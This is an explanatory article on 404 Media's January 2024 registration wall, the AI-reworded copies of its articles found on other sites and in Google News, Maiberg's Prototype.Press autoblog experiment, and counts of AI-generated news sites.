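# 404 Media's registration wall, the AI-rewritten copies of its articles, and the dispute over AI crawlers

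## The copied articles 404 Media found, August 2023 to January 2024

Four journalists founded, own and run the technology news site 404 Media. In January 2024 they put most of its articles behind a registration wall, which requires readers to open a free account with an email address. The founders wanted to reach their readers directly. A more unusual reason was that they had found other websites publishing machine-reworded copies of their reporting. Google News, which gathers and ranks articles from many outlets, listed at least one of those sites. The episode was an early, small instance of a wider dispute between news publishers and the companies whose programs collect web pages for use in AI.

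The four founders came from Motherboard, the technology section of the media company Vice. Jason Koebler had been its editor in chief, Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole two of its top editors, and Joseph Cox one of its writers, according to a New York Times report that Talking Biz News quoted. Vice declared bankruptcy in 2023. In CJR's *404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism* (2024), Cole said the idea for the new site came partly from the bankruptcy filings, which showed that several executives had collected large bonuses while the company faltered. 404 Media started publishing in August 2023. Each founder put in around $1,000 for a domain, email accounts and publishing software, and all four lived on their savings, according to 404 Media (2024). MediaPost's *404 Media Says It Is Profitable Six Months In* reports that they had the money back within about six months.

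404 Media's journalists promised in their founding post that all articles would be free for a week, after which some would go behind a paywall. Articles based mainly on public records requests would stay free. Almost everything remained free for five months, with no wall of any kind, according to *We Need Your Email Address*, the January 2024 post explaining the new registration requirement. The "vast, vast majority" of their income came from paying subscribers, who got extra articles and podcast episodes and an ad-free site. Newsletter sponsors brought in a little more, though none had signed up for January or February, and the site's automated ads earned "pennies".

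Under that model, 404 Media could lose a potential subscriber when someone read a copy, because a person who finds the story on another site may never learn who reported it. A site that earns its money from page views loses a fraction of a cent each time someone reads a copy instead of the original.

### Three uses of a scraped article

Scraping means using software to copy the contents of web pages. The founders complained of "AI stealing our work", a phrase that can cover three practices. The first is republication, which the founders had found, where software rewords an article and someone publishes the result elsewhere as a new piece. The second is training, where a developer adds the article to the material a model learns from, and readers may never see a copy. The third is AI answers, where a search engine or chatbot writes a reply from pages it has fetched, and the user may read the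 reply instead of those pages.

That winter, The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and Google was testing its Search Generative Experience, which put AI-written answers at the top of search results. 9to5Google's *Google says it focuses on the ‘quality of content’ in News* (2024) included the complaint that this feature drew on sites around the web, no longer showed links to them prominently and largely buried news results. Gizmodo's *Google Sheds Responsibility for AI Sites Dominating Search Results* said Google differed little in principle from the copyists, since Google's answers would also draw on the work of human journalists.

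These practices pose different practical problems for publishers. Republishers are usually obscure operators who compete with a particular story within hours or days of its publication, and a publisher can hope to thwart them by hiding the text. Hiding an article has no effect on a model already trained on it. AI answers come from companies that the publisher may depend on for new readers. The practices are also linked, because the newer rewording tools run on language models that developers trained on text from the web.

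### How a spinner makes a copy

An article spinner is software that rewords an existing article so that it can pass as a new one. Older spinners replace words with synonyms but keep the word order, which garbles names and idioms. A language model can recast whole sentences or write a new article from the same outline. Operators reword articles because a search engine can match a word-for-word copy to its original far more easily than a paraphrase. Business Insider's *AI spam is already starting to ruin the internet* (2024) explained that the operator earns money from advertisements on the page.

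Koebler spent several weeks trying such tools. One of them, SpinRewriter, offered 1,000 slightly different versions of an article with one click. A paid plugin let customers send these versions automatically to any number of sites running WordPress, a common publishing program, and manage all the sites from one dashboard. Each copy then takes almost no work, so an operator loses little if almost every version fails.

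Byword, a rival product that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, generated articles from links and invited customers to paste in links to their competitors' articles. Koebler opened an account, entered links to some 404 Media stories and immediately got back articles with generated images. 404 Media judged the articles "not good" but "article-shaped". Byword could also write social media posts to promote them.

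The company's best advertisement was what the marketer Jake Ward called an "SEO heist". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher. Ward exported a competitor's sitemap, the file that lists a website's pages, and used Byword to turn the list into titles, headings and then complete articles. Posting as jakezward, he said that the method had produced 1,800 articles in a few hours and had since taken 3.6 million visits from competitors. He then invited readers to try Byword with five free articles. The method chiefly copied the competitor's choice of subjects, which a comparison of sentences might not catch.

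The traffic did not last. The Decoder's *AI-powered "SEO Heist"* (2023) cited Business Insider's finding that the target was Exceljet, a site of Microsoft Excel tutorials, and that Ward's client was Causal, a startup selling business planning software. The web analytics company Ahrefs estimated that Causal's visits fell from 610,000 in early October 2023 to 190,000 in mid-December, slightly below the roughly 200,000 from before the campaign. The drop suggests that Google could undo such a gain within months, but that would do little to help a news site, because its stories draw most of their readers in the first days.

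### The copies of 404 Media's articles

In December 2023 the founders noticed that bots were scraping their articles and that paraphrased versions were appearing on websites they had never heard of. The most serious case involved an investigation by Cole. Researchers at Stanford University had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to images that developers used to train image generators. Outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. 404 Media later mistakenly called the dataset a language model. The Stanford Internet Observatory published its own account, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Cole's article, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, also reported that LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, was withdrawing it, and drew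 on public chat messages in which LAION's leaders had discussed the danger as early as 2021. According to the founders, the story took nearly a year, starting before the site existed, and required a lawyer's advice.

A site called Nation World News soon carried a version whose headline began "They Delete A Database To Train AI Generative Images". The new headline suggests that somebody deleted a database in order to train a model on abuse images, when in fact LAION withdrew the dataset because of what it contained.

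Koebler wrote *No Record of 'Russian Economist' Who Flew to LAX Without a Ticket* for 404 Media with Court Watch, an outlet that finds overlooked court records. The article, based on an FBI agent's affidavit, described a man who flew from Copenhagen to Los Angeles with no passport, no ticket and no entry on the passenger list. A site called Clayton County Register published the story under the headline "LAX Passenger Arrives on International Flight Without Passport, Visa, Ticket, Report Says". Any outlet could have read the same affidavit, so the headline alone does not show whose article the software reworded. 404 Media's founders believed it was Koebler's and described the site as full of AI-cloned articles.

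The most revealing pair of copies came from a lighthearted interview that Maiberg did for 404 Media in September 2023. John Hittler, a business coach, joked that he had the worst surname in human history and explained that it had its advantages. Nation World News published a version in which Hittler "Reveals How He Discovered Its Benefits", and in the version on a separate site, World Nation News, he "Discovered Its Advantages". The headlines differ by little more than a synonym, as one would expect from software that produces many versions of one text. The interview was about three months old when the founders noticed the problem, so either the copying had begun well before December or the copyists were working back through the archive.

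The number of readers the copies took is unknown. Business Insider reported that copies sometimes appeared above the originals in Google's search results. Maiberg, in an email that MediaPost quoted, said that AI content mills were "gaming the system to get more views than our original reporting". Neither gave a figure. The founders named a handful of cases but did not estimate a total.

### The Google News investigation and Google's replies

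AI sites also copied articles from other publishers. Late in 2023, Seth Weintraub of 9to5Google complained that such sites were copying articles from its sister site Electrek and getting them into Google News almost immediately. *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* (Cox, 2024), published on 18 January 2024, described a series of similar cases, most of them involving articles copied from outlets other than 404 Media. Brian Penny, a ghostwriter, had first pointed out some of the articles to Cox.

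The copies turned up in topic searches on Google News. Cox searched for "Star Wars theory", limited the results to the past 24 hours and found an article on Worldtimetodays.com, a site crowded with advertisements. It closely matched a piece that the entertainment site Distractify had published a day earlier, down to the author's photograph, but it addressed "war of stars fans", the kind of mistake synonym-swapping software makes with a film title. The copy's listed author had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours. Another article on the site came from Heavy.com and still had Heavy.com's watermark on its artwork.

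Penny's screenshots of a search for "midjourney", the name of an AI image generator, led to two sites, WatchdogWire and Examiner.com. Both regularly ran stories that resembled those of Watcher.Guru, a news site with 2.1 million Twitter followers, and used the same pictures. Whoever ran Watcher.Guru's account told 404 Media that the two sites were using AI to steal its content. One of WatchdogWire's listed authors was credited with more than 500 articles in 30 days. He was also head of SEO at Sproutica, a company whose domain appeared in Examiner.com's contact address.

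Someone at that address, who signed as "Nabeel", answered Cox's questions and confirmed that Examiner.com used AI to copy other people's articles. Nabeel said a writer proofread the copies because the software sometimes produced text out of context. Nabeel described the site as an experiment with disappointing results, saying that more than 400 stories had drawn fewer than 1,000 visits. Nabeel had reason to play the business down, and nobody checked the number, but it is the only traffic figure in Cox's article for any of the copying sites. Examiner.com also had an advantage over new sites, because a legitimate news service had once used the domain. Cox suggested that Google News might have accepted some such sites long before AI writing tools reached the public.

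Google told Cox that its ranking focuses "on the quality of the content, rather than how it was produced". It treats automatically generated text as spam when someone produces it mainly to rank well, and acts against it under its policies. Google also said that it considers websites for Google News automatically, and that its systems aim to reward original work but can take time to identify new sites. After Cox approached Google, the WatchdogWire and Examiner.com articles disappeared from the "midjourney" results. Cox repeatedly asked whether Google had removed them, but it did not answer. Meanwhile, Byword was assuring its customers that Google did not penalise articles simply for being AI-written. That assurance was consistent with Google's stated focus on quality but did not reflect its spam policy.

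Google responded more sharply once other outlets had picked up the report, telling Engadget and Gizmodo that the sites had appeared only for "artificially narrow queries", including ones that filtered out the date of the original article. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, said the screenshots showed results sorted by date, and that a user who sorts that way is asking Google to ignore its usual ranking by relevance. Nieman Lab (2024) reprinted his remark from the trade site Search Engine Roundtable. Sullivan also conceded that Google could do better, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2024). Engadget agreed that finding the copies had required "heavily manipulating the search results", apologised for overstating the issue and changed its headline, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Content Can Sometimes Slip Into Your Google News Feed*.

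Google's objection is reasonable in the Star Wars case. A copy is always newer than its original, so any setting that favours recent articles favours the copy, and a 24-hour limit may exclude an original published the day before. Such a search cannot establish "boosting", the verb in Cox's headline. The objection is weaker elsewhere. Another of Penny's screenshots showed an article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC alongside what looked like a rewrite of it on a site called PiPa News, so no date setting had hidden the original there. Gizmodo could not confirm what Google said about filters, and a 24-hour limit is a reasonable choice for somebody looking for news. Google also did not explain why sites like these were eligible for Google News.

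Cox also complained that 404 Media's own articles did not appear in topic searches. The site had investigated the AI company Civitai at length, yet a search for the company's name brought up only other outlets' reporting and articles that summarised 404 Media's. Sullivan replied that new publications can take time to appear. He encouraged 404 Media, like any publication with a paywall or other gate, to let in Google's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically and collects their contents. A site can show the crawler the full text and still require readers to sign up, so this need not, in Sullivan's words, "allow readers to bypass registration". Sullivan's post appears in *Google Denies Allegations of Promoting Low-Quality AI-Generated Content*, from Ezoic, a company that sells services to web publishers. Terrence Timmons, the host of Ezoic's podcast, took a harsher view, saying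 that someone whose site was not ranking had looked for a reason and settled on AI.

Timmons ignores most of the article, which dealt with the work of Distractify, Heavy.com, Watcher.Guru and CBC. Sullivan's advice was sound for a gated site, but gating cannot explain why 404 Media was missing from topic searches. The site was already missing before it had a registration wall, when, as Gizmodo pointed out, only a small subset of its articles was behind a paywall.

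Slow recognition by Google News is the more likely cause. According to a Google help page, Google News finds sites by algorithm and publishers do not have to apply, so 404 Media had missed no obvious step. The owner of another small news site wrote in *Getting Posts Picked Up In Google News*, a thread on the forum for the publishing software Ghost, that the site took about 15 months to appear. By then the owner had paid a programmer for improvements and contacted Google News, but could not tell whether either had helped. 404 Media, which also runs on Ghost, was five months old when Cox's article came out.

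A site called Digital Information World soon published a nearly unreadable version of the article itself under the headline "AI-Produced Content Is Being Marketed Across Google News". The byline named a dental surgeon. By the founders' count, a new article appeared under the surgeon's name roughly every six minutes, all day long. Google News listed that site too.

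## The registration wall of January 2024: how it works, the case for it and the objections

The founders explained the registration wall in *We Need Your Email Address* on 26 January 2024, about a week after it went up. Before the launch, they had considered a paywall on every article, and 404 Media called this one of the most difficult decisions of the launch. They decided against it because they wanted as many people as possible to read their work. The registration wall was a compromise. Visitors without an account were now asked to sign up on most articles. Those who gave an email address could keep reading for free, and they also received an email with the day's biggest story and a round-up every Friday. The behind-the-scenes part of the round-up remained a benefit for paying subscribers.

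Registering takes no password. As 404 Media's *We Don't Want Your Password* explains, the reader enters an email address and logs in by clicking a link the site sends there. The login usually lasts for weeks or months on the same browser, according to the site's help page.

### How Ghost withholds an article

Ghost, the software 404 Media uses to publish, gives every article an access level. Ghost's *Protected content* lists the main ones: public, members only (which includes people with free accounts) and paid members only. Ghost sends the text to visitors whose level is high enough. Other visitors get a prompt to sign up or upgrade in its place, according to Ghost's developer documentation. An editor can also place a divider in the article, and everyone can read the text above it. Ghost's *Public previews* recommends this as a way to tempt visitors into registering and to give search engines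 something to index.

This check happens on the server, before the page reaches the visitor. Some other systems send the whole article and then cover it using JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Anyone who turns JavaScript off can read the article, and so can a scraper that never runs it. Ghost doesn't send the article text to visitors who fail the check. Ghost's *Is it possible to get around the login system using incognito mode* (2023) says this is not possible.

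A simple scraper has no account, so it collects only the headline, perhaps a few opening lines, and the prompt to register. An article spinner can do little with that. Headlines remain visible because Ghost lists members-only articles in a site's archives by default. Jake Ward's "SEO heist" needed little more than a list of titles, but it produced tutorials on a well-known subject, whereas software with only the headline of an investigation has to invent the findings.

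Ghost checks whether a visitor has an account, but not whether the visitor is human. A program with its own mailbox could enter an address, open the emailed link and stay logged in for weeks. It could also copy articles from the newsletters or, with a paid subscription, from the full-text feed that 404 Media added in March 2024. None of this is difficult to set up. The wall protects articles largely because an operator who copies from many sites has little reason to make even that effort for one small site.

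### What the wall covers in 2026

404 Media's founders have kept their early promise not to charge for stories based on public records requests. The main reason, Cox said in the site's *Behind the Blog*, is that people should be able to see public records without paying. Each of these stories carries a note explaining this and inviting readers to subscribe or donate, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wired and 404 Media make FOIA reporting free*.

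The policy matters most for 404 Media's reporting on Flock, a company with licence-plate cameras that police forces across the United States can search. The site published the records along with the articles, and Cox said that local journalists then filed the same records requests for their own towns. 404 Media also reported in August 2025 that it had paid for professional Spanish translations of much of its immigration coverage and published them without a paywall.

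"Free" in these cases means free of charge, though readers may still have had to register. In its January 2024 post, 404 Media said the wall covered "most" articles, but in a post two months later it said "all of our posts".

It is harder to tell how much readers can see with a free account today. In August 2026, 404 Media's sign-up page offered free members a weekly round-up, emails about big scoops and "access to a few specific members-only posts". Unlimited access came with the Supporter tier, at $10 a month or $100 a year. On 30 November, *Support CYBER JOURNALISM With Our Cyber Monday Sale* (Cox, 2026) again listed unlimited access first among the paid benefits.

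Read literally, these terms give free members much less than they had in January 2024, when an email address opened most of the site. But paying subscribers already had "unlimited" access then, so that word isn't evidence of a change. The line about "a few" posts could mean either that most articles now require payment or that most require no account.

### The founders' case

The January post made several claims for the wall, and the evidence for them is uneven. The boldest was that requiring an email address had "for the moment" stopped AI tools from scraping and repurposing the site's articles. The founders had only about a week of experience with the wall and did not say how they had checked. A week without known copies could mean that the wall was working, but also that the copyists were busy with other sites or that nobody had yet found the new copies. In March 2024 404 Media wrote that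 the wall had "for the most part" had its intended effect, again without a count. The way Ghost works is a better reason to believe the claim, because a scraper that could fetch a whole article in December would have got a sign-up prompt in late January.

The founders also wrote that having readers' email addresses would make them less dependent on social media and let them "bypass Google altogether". They had watched newsrooms cut staff after Facebook changed its algorithm, and they thought Elon Musk had ruined Twitter. At earlier jobs they had sat through meetings with SEO consultants, and they described outlets choosing stories by whether a high search ranking looked "winnable". They expected AI to make search worse. Researchers who had studied declining results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo told Koebler that ChatGPT could produce text indistinguishable from the output of a content farm,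 a site that mass-produces cheap articles to attract search traffic.

Email reaches only readers who have already signed up, and the wall does not help new readers find the site. In an August 2024 post, 404 Media called discoverability its biggest challenge and complained that search engines did not index the site properly. A year later, the founders named word of mouth as their most important source of new readers. Some people who register also never see the emails, because they use a work address and their employer's filters block the messages.

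The last claim was that more registered readers would mean more paying ones. After the first week, the founders reported that the mailing list was growing and that more people were quickly becoming paid subscribers. They thought the welcome email might be partly responsible, since it told new members about changes the site's journalism had brought about. By March, "a notable portion" of the free members had started to pay. This is the best supported of the three claims because the founders could see in their records which free members had started paying, though they could not tell how many would have paid anyway.

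The post hardly mentions training AI models, although the phrase "AI stealing our work" appears at the top. Apart from a sarcastic aside about OpenAI's respect for journalism, its complaint is about people who reword articles and publish the results. The founders never claimed that the wall would keep their work out of training data, but much of the later criticism came from people who were thinking mainly about training.

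### Readers' complaints and the open web

The first critics were readers. The founders described "a small but very vocal group" who found the wall gross, manipulative or coercive. They responded mostly by describing the state of journalism. They said newspapers were failing at a rate of two a week, nearly all their friends had been laid off at some point, and the New York Times could not and would not do many of the stories that 404 Media did. This explains why a small site wants email addresses, but doesn't answer readers who object to handing one over.

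A better answer is that 404 Media asks for little. Its privacy policy says that a free account requires an email address "and that's it", though the site also collects some information automatically. Members can turn off every newsletter and keep the account, so they don't have to receive emails in order to read. Anonymity is harder to recover, because a login can tie each visit to an email address, and Ghost assigns every member an identifier that a publisher can pass to analytics tools. Readers have to trust 404 Media not to exploit this, though its reporters investigate advertising surveillance and would have a good deal to lose if it did.

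A broader criticism came in mid-2024 from the writer Molly White, who has worked on freely licensed projects for more than a decade. White's post *Fighting bots is fighting humans* argued that every barrier lets some bots through and keeps some humans out, and that a website's owner can only choose where to set the cutoff. White feared that media outlets would set it "too far in the anti-human direction". The post did not name 404 Media, but the description fits its wall, which keeps out anyone who will not register and can let in a bot with an email address.

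In a later essay, *Wait, not like that*, White wrote that people who build registration walls probably did not mean to limit their work to readers willing to hand over personal information and risk endless spam. White thought they probably did not mean to make the work harder to find either, which happens when a wall also blocks search engines and social media previews.

The essay is mainly about people who give their work away, such as Wikipedia's editors, and its argument is strongest for them. An encyclopedia that requires registration defeats its purpose. 404 Media sells subscriptions, and some of its potential income may go to whoever republishes its articles. But White's newsletter is also funded by its readers, and it asks them to subscribe without requiring it. A small publication can therefore operate without a wall, though a newsletter by one writer needs less income than a newsroom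 of four.

The technologist Ben Werdmuller changed emphasis over the same months. In January 2024 Werdmuller was sympathetic, writing that if free publication only fed spam sites, it "could be the death of the open web". Publishers usually wanted email addresses as protection against unpredictable changes by social networks, and Werdmuller had not seen one cite AI scraping before. But in a response to White, also called *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, Werdmuller opposed "the 404 Media approach", arguing that forcing everyone to register was not a great experience for anyone and doubting that a publisher could sustain it.

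By then Werdmuller's main concern was AI training, in which large companies copy the work of people "living on a shoestring" without their knowledge. Werdmuller preferred listing AI crawlers in robots.txt, the file where site owners name the crawlers they want to keep out, but conceded that this might not work very well. It would be close to useless against the spinners who led 404 Media to build the wall, because obeying the file is voluntary and people who copy articles for a living have no reason to obey it.

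404 Media's own account partly supports Werdmuller on the reader's experience. The most common problem with the emailed links occurs on phones. Tapping the link in the Gmail app opens the site in Gmail's built-in browser and logs the reader in only there, so the wall is back when the reader later visits the site in Safari. The founders called this frustrating and blamed the design of the mobile web, but readers would not have this problem if the site had no wall.

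The doubt about sustainability looks weaker now. 404 Media was still selling subscriptions in November 2026, and other publishers have put up walls of their own. EUobserver, a news site that covers the European Union, began requiring an email address in 2024 and explained the decision in a post inspired by 404 Media's. Hyperallergic, an art magazine in Brooklyn, followed in September 2026 with a required sign-in and some articles for paying readers only. It had promised in 2020 not to put its journalism behind a paywall, but it now cited AI scraping and falling revenue from advertising and search, as Schrader (2026) reported in *Hyperallergic adds paid-only articles and sign-in requirement*. Other publishers evidently think such a wall is worthwhile, although Hyperallergic's decision to charge for some articles suggests that it did not expect registration alone to be enough.

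### Search engines and the broken RSS feed

White's point about search applies to any site on Ghost, because a search engine's crawler has no account and Ghost treats it like any other logged-out visitor. In the Ghost user forum thread *Will members only post affect seo?*, someone answering for the company advised publishers who care about search to make whole articles public, or at least to leave a generous preview above the divider.

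Google's Danny Sullivan had suggested a third option to 404 Media, showing the full text to Google's crawler and the wall to everyone else. Ghost's standard settings do not seem to allow this. According to Ghost's help page, a publisher can show an article to logged-out visitors only by making it public, so an exception for Google would presumably require custom work. In August 2024 the founders thanked Jon Henshaw of Coywolf for help with "some Google indexing problems", but did not say what the problems were or whether the wall had caused them.

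The damage to RSS is much clearer. An RSS feed is a machine-readable list of a site's new articles, which people follow in a reading app. The apps could not log in, so once the wall went up they showed only the first few lines of each article. This affected paying subscribers too, and the founders admitted in March 2024 that they had "unintentionally made our product worse for people who are paying us money".

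An ordinary full-text feed would have solved the subscribers' problem, but it would also have let others bypass the registration wall, because anyone with a feed's address can read it. The founders knew of one Ghost site that had offered all its paying readers the same feed. The address leaked, and the site could not block people who hadn't paid without also cutting off its subscribers.

Podcast publishers had already found a way around this by giving each paying listener a private feed with its own address. A show with 5,000 subscribers has 5,000 copies of the same feed, and the publisher can switch off one without affecting the rest. The founders could find no such system for Ghost, and the podcast companies they approached had no time to build one, so the founders paid two other firms to do it. FeedPress extracts the full text from Ghost, creates the individual feeds and watches for leaks.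 Outpost matches the feeds to the membership list, so that a feed stops when its owner's subscription ends. Koebler announced the service on the Ghost forum as Jason404media. According to a technical description in the same thread, the service does not share subscribers' email addresses with FeedPress.

Other publishers could then buy the same service, and Aftermath, another subscription site, did. 404 Media has kept its feed for paying subscribers because it costs money every month to run. Readers with free accounts who followed the site by RSS therefore lost the full articles in their feeds in January 2024 and did not get them back.

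The private feed also creates a new way to copy articles, because it delivers their full text in a form that software can read, without a login. Leak monitoring may catch a feed address that a subscriber posts publicly, but a copyist who pays for a subscription and reads a single feed would look much like any other customer.

### Subscribers and income

The business did well after the wall went up, though the founders have given few numbers publicly. MediaPost reported in February 2024 that the site was profitable. In August 2024 the founders called it sustainable and said they had hired an audio engineer for their podcast. By August 2025 they had added a weekly science newsletter, another regular reporter and part-time help with social media. They had also paid a lawyer to fight off a subpoena from the attorney general of Texas, who wanted to know their sources for an article.

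It is impossible to say how much of this the wall caused. Even the encouraging first week is hard to interpret. Cox's investigation of Google News had come out on 18 January, and several larger outlets had picked it up. The wall followed within days, and then four journalists published a long post telling readers why they needed support. Any of these could have brought in subscribers.

Over the longer run, the founders gave most of the credit to their reporting. They wrote in 2025 that an important article brings new readers, some of whom subscribe, which pays for more articles and attracts more tips. They added that they had "no real way of knowing" where new subscribers came from or what had finally led them to pay.

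The rise in 404 Media's subscriptions in early 2024 is weak evidence for the registration wall if subscriptions can also rise after a publisher removes a barrier. Cox said that making public-records stories free "does pay off" for the business as well as for the journalism. Wired, which republishes some of 404 Media's work, also dropped its paywall for such stories, and its editor, Katie Drummond, reported a "huge increase in subscribers" after the announcement. Neither Cox nor Drummond offered a controlled comparison, and both publications continued to charge for other work.

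## The business of copying news after the wall, June 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, five months after 404 Media introduced its registration wall, Emanuel Maiberg paid a freelancer to build a website that would copy 404 Media's reporting. He wanted to see whether AI could replace him and the other founders. The result was an autoblog, a website that automatically fetches, rewrites and publishes other sites' articles. 404 Media published his account as *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI*.

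Other journalists had already shown how cheap such sites were. Jack Brewster, writing in the Wall Street Journal, had paid $105 for one that favoured a candidate in Ohio's Senate race and included praise of him in sports news and obituaries. Maiberg instead wanted the software to do his job.

### Building Prototype.Press

Maiberg looked for help on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. A search for "automated news" turned up 471 sellers, who charged between $10 and $300 a site. He chose Mohamed Sawah. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had identified Sawah as the maker of four AI-generated news sites. Sawah sent Maiberg a list of 36 recent sites. One had copied an NBC Sports Chicago article so literally that it kept the line naming the sponsor, an insurance agent.

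Sawah built the site on WordPress from existing products. A plugin called WordPress Automatic, on sale since March 2011 and sold almost 40,000 times, fetched articles from other websites and posted them. ChatGPT reworded the articles, which the plugin's earlier customers had done with "spinners", programs that replace words with synonyms. When Sawah asked Maiberg what kind of technology news he wanted, Maiberg said hard news and mentioned that he liked 404 Media and The Verge. Sawah advised against AI-generated pictures because they would cost more and might be inaccurate. He suggested also taking the pictures from the copied sites, and Maiberg agreed.

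Two days later Prototype.Press was running. Maiberg's share of the work had taken less than an hour. On 17 June the site published 53 articles, while 404 Media's four journalists publish two to six a day. Its dashboard showed that it was rewriting articles from 404 Media, Wired, CNET, The Verge and the innovation section of Forbes. According to 404 Media, the founders were briefly amused, then noticed that the site had also taken an in-depth Wired investigation. Maiberg put the site behind a maintenance page, but it kept producing articles.

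Maiberg found the copies well written and spotted no factual errors, but they showed signs of having been rewritten. The headline *AI Images in Google Search Results Have Opened a Portal to Hell* became "AI-generated images in Google Search Results have provided access to an alternate reality". That copy referred several times to "the author" without naming Maiberg or linking to his work. The copy of another of his articles, about people who got around the safeguards of the video generator Dream Machine to make pornography, ended with an added paragraph about "responsible and ethical use". Many articles on the site ended with similar platitudes.

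Rewording a finished article requires less invention than writing one from scratch, and some AI-run news sites do much worse than reword. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described a site called News-USA Today that had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. His post appears under Techdirt's *slop journalism* tag.

The education researcher Stephen Downes thought Maiberg's headline was misleading, because rewriting copied text is not the same as having AI write a news site. Maiberg makes much the same point in the article, that Prototype.Press could only rearrange what somebody else had reported.

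### What a copying site costs and earns

Sawah first quoted $100, then charged $250 because the basic package did not include AI. The domain and a year's hosting cost $59.88 and the plugin $42, which leaves $13.75 of the $365.63 total for tax and fees. The total appears to exclude ChatGPT's usage charges, since 404 Media already had access for its reporting.

AJ Kohn, a search consultant whose clients include Pinterest, estimated from sites he runs on the side that some autoblogs earn $20 per thousand views. At that rate, Prototype.Press would have recovered its cost after about 18,300 views. Kohn thought such a site could easily get 500,000 views before Google noticed, which would bring in about $10,000.

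The operator of Examiner.com, by contrast, had reported fewer than 1,000 visits. If each visitor read one page, that comes to less than $20. Neither man's figures came with records, and Sawah said only that his clients' earnings varied a lot. But the two accounts are compatible, because one site that reached Kohn's 500,000 views would pay for 27 sites like Prototype.Press, so an operator can afford many failures. This calculation depends heavily on the advertising rate, though. At $2 per thousand views, a single site would need about 183,000 views to break even.

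Some operators build sites in bulk. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) described one such network, AutoBait, which covered its sites in advertisements. DoubleVerify, a company that checks where online advertisements appear, estimated that AutoBait's owners spent less than $2.25 on each article page. At Kohn's rate, a page that cost $2.25 would need about 113 views to pay for itself.

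### The replies, and Google's March 2024 update

Sawah told Maiberg that most of his clients used the generated text to help them write, and that he always advised them to credit their sources. Prototype.Press, which he had built, gave Maiberg no credit. Muhammad Atef, the plugin's developer, said his company did not encourage theft and published instructions for blocking the plugin from a site, and that users were responsible for what they copied. He also said people copied and resold the plugin itself.

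Fiverr said it did not ban autoblogs because some draw on material that anyone may reuse, such as government publications or Wikimedia content. Its rules require sellers to respect copyright, and it said it removes services that break them. The argument about reusable material hardly covers an autoblog that takes its articles from Wired and Forbes. OpenAI did not respond.

Atef thought the problem of copies outranking originals had been solved for more than a decade, although Business Insider had reported cases only months earlier. Google's spokesperson made the more modest claim that its systems target unoriginal content produced in bulk to manipulate rankings, and pointed to an update from that March.

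Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) announced changes to its ranking systems and three new spam policies. The one that best fits an autoblog prohibits "scaled content abuse", producing many pages mainly to rank well. Google had long prohibited doing this by automation. The new policy applies whether software, people or both produced the pages, so Google no longer has to work out who or what wrote them. A second policy covers buying expired domains to exploit their old reputation, and a third covers outside material that a reputable site hosts mainly for its ranking.

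Google expected the update, combined with work it had begun in 2022, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April it raised the figure to 45%. Google did not explain in the announcement how it measured the reduction. Prototype.Press can't be used to test the update either, because the site was public for only about a week and had almost no visitors.

Kohn mostly agreed with Google. He said that autoblogs had existed for at least 15 years and that Google had become good at keeping them from ranking highly. But he had seen sites gain a lot of traffic quickly and "make a boatload of money" before they disappeared.

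### What the experiment says about the wall

Prototype.Press published a rewrite of one of 404 Media's articles on the day the original appeared, although the founders had believed in January that the wall was stopping such copies. It is uncertain how much of the original the software had received.

Maiberg never saw the instructions that Sawah gave ChatGPT. Judging by the copies and the dashboard, he thought the site sent ChatGPT other sites' RSS feeds to summarize. 404 Media's public feed had contained only the first few lines of each article since January, and Maiberg does not mention giving the plugin a login or a subscriber's private feed.

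The plugin can also copy from web pages, where a visitor without an account may see more. 404 Media's page for Maiberg's article on the experiment shows a registration notice and then the first three paragraphs, about 230 words in all. That is enough material for a short article like those on Prototype.Press.

The published evidence doesn't show whether the plugin had the full text, the feed or the open paragraphs. One sentence in the "alternate reality" article casts doubt on whether policies on AI-generated content work, which sounds like something from further down the original. But ChatGPT had given the Dream Machine article an ending that Maiberg never wrote, so it may have added this sentence too.

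If the plugin had the full text, something got past the wall. If it had only the opening, the wall worked as designed but didn't prevent an uncredited copy. That copy would lack most of the reporting, but Maiberg thought his site's articles were good enough for people who read a headline and skim the rest, as he believes most readers do.

The experiment was a harder test of the wall than ordinary copying would be, because Maiberg had named 404 Media as a model for the site. An operator with no particular interest in 404 Media could drop it and lose very little, since 404 Media could have supplied at most about six of the day's 53 articles.

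### Counting AI-written news sites

The best-known count of AI-written news sites comes from NewsGuard. In April 2023 its analysts found 49 sites that AI software appeared to have written mostly or entirely, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. O’Connor (2024) reported in *Watch Out* that they had found 1,121 by November 2024. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) put the total at 3,006 and said it was growing by 300 to 500 a month.

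To qualify, a site must get a substantial part of its content from AI, fail to disclose this clearly, and look as if people wrote it. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues also require strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. They found qualifying sites in 16 languages.

Part of the growth probably reflects better detection. In 2023 the analysts searched for phrases typical of chatbots, which finds only careless operators. By 2026 NewsGuard was using detection software from Pangram Labs and having analysts check the results. The list grew by an average of about 120 sites a month between November 2024 and March 2026, and the jump to the recent rate of 300 to 500 a month coincided with the launch of the new system. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, who have more reason to buy it if the problem is large.

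NewsGuard's total is almost certainly too low. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's figure for all languages. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Manach began looking in early 2024, when Google Alerts sent him to unfamiliar sites whose journalists did not exist. Their articles were translated from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or paraphrased from other journalists' work.

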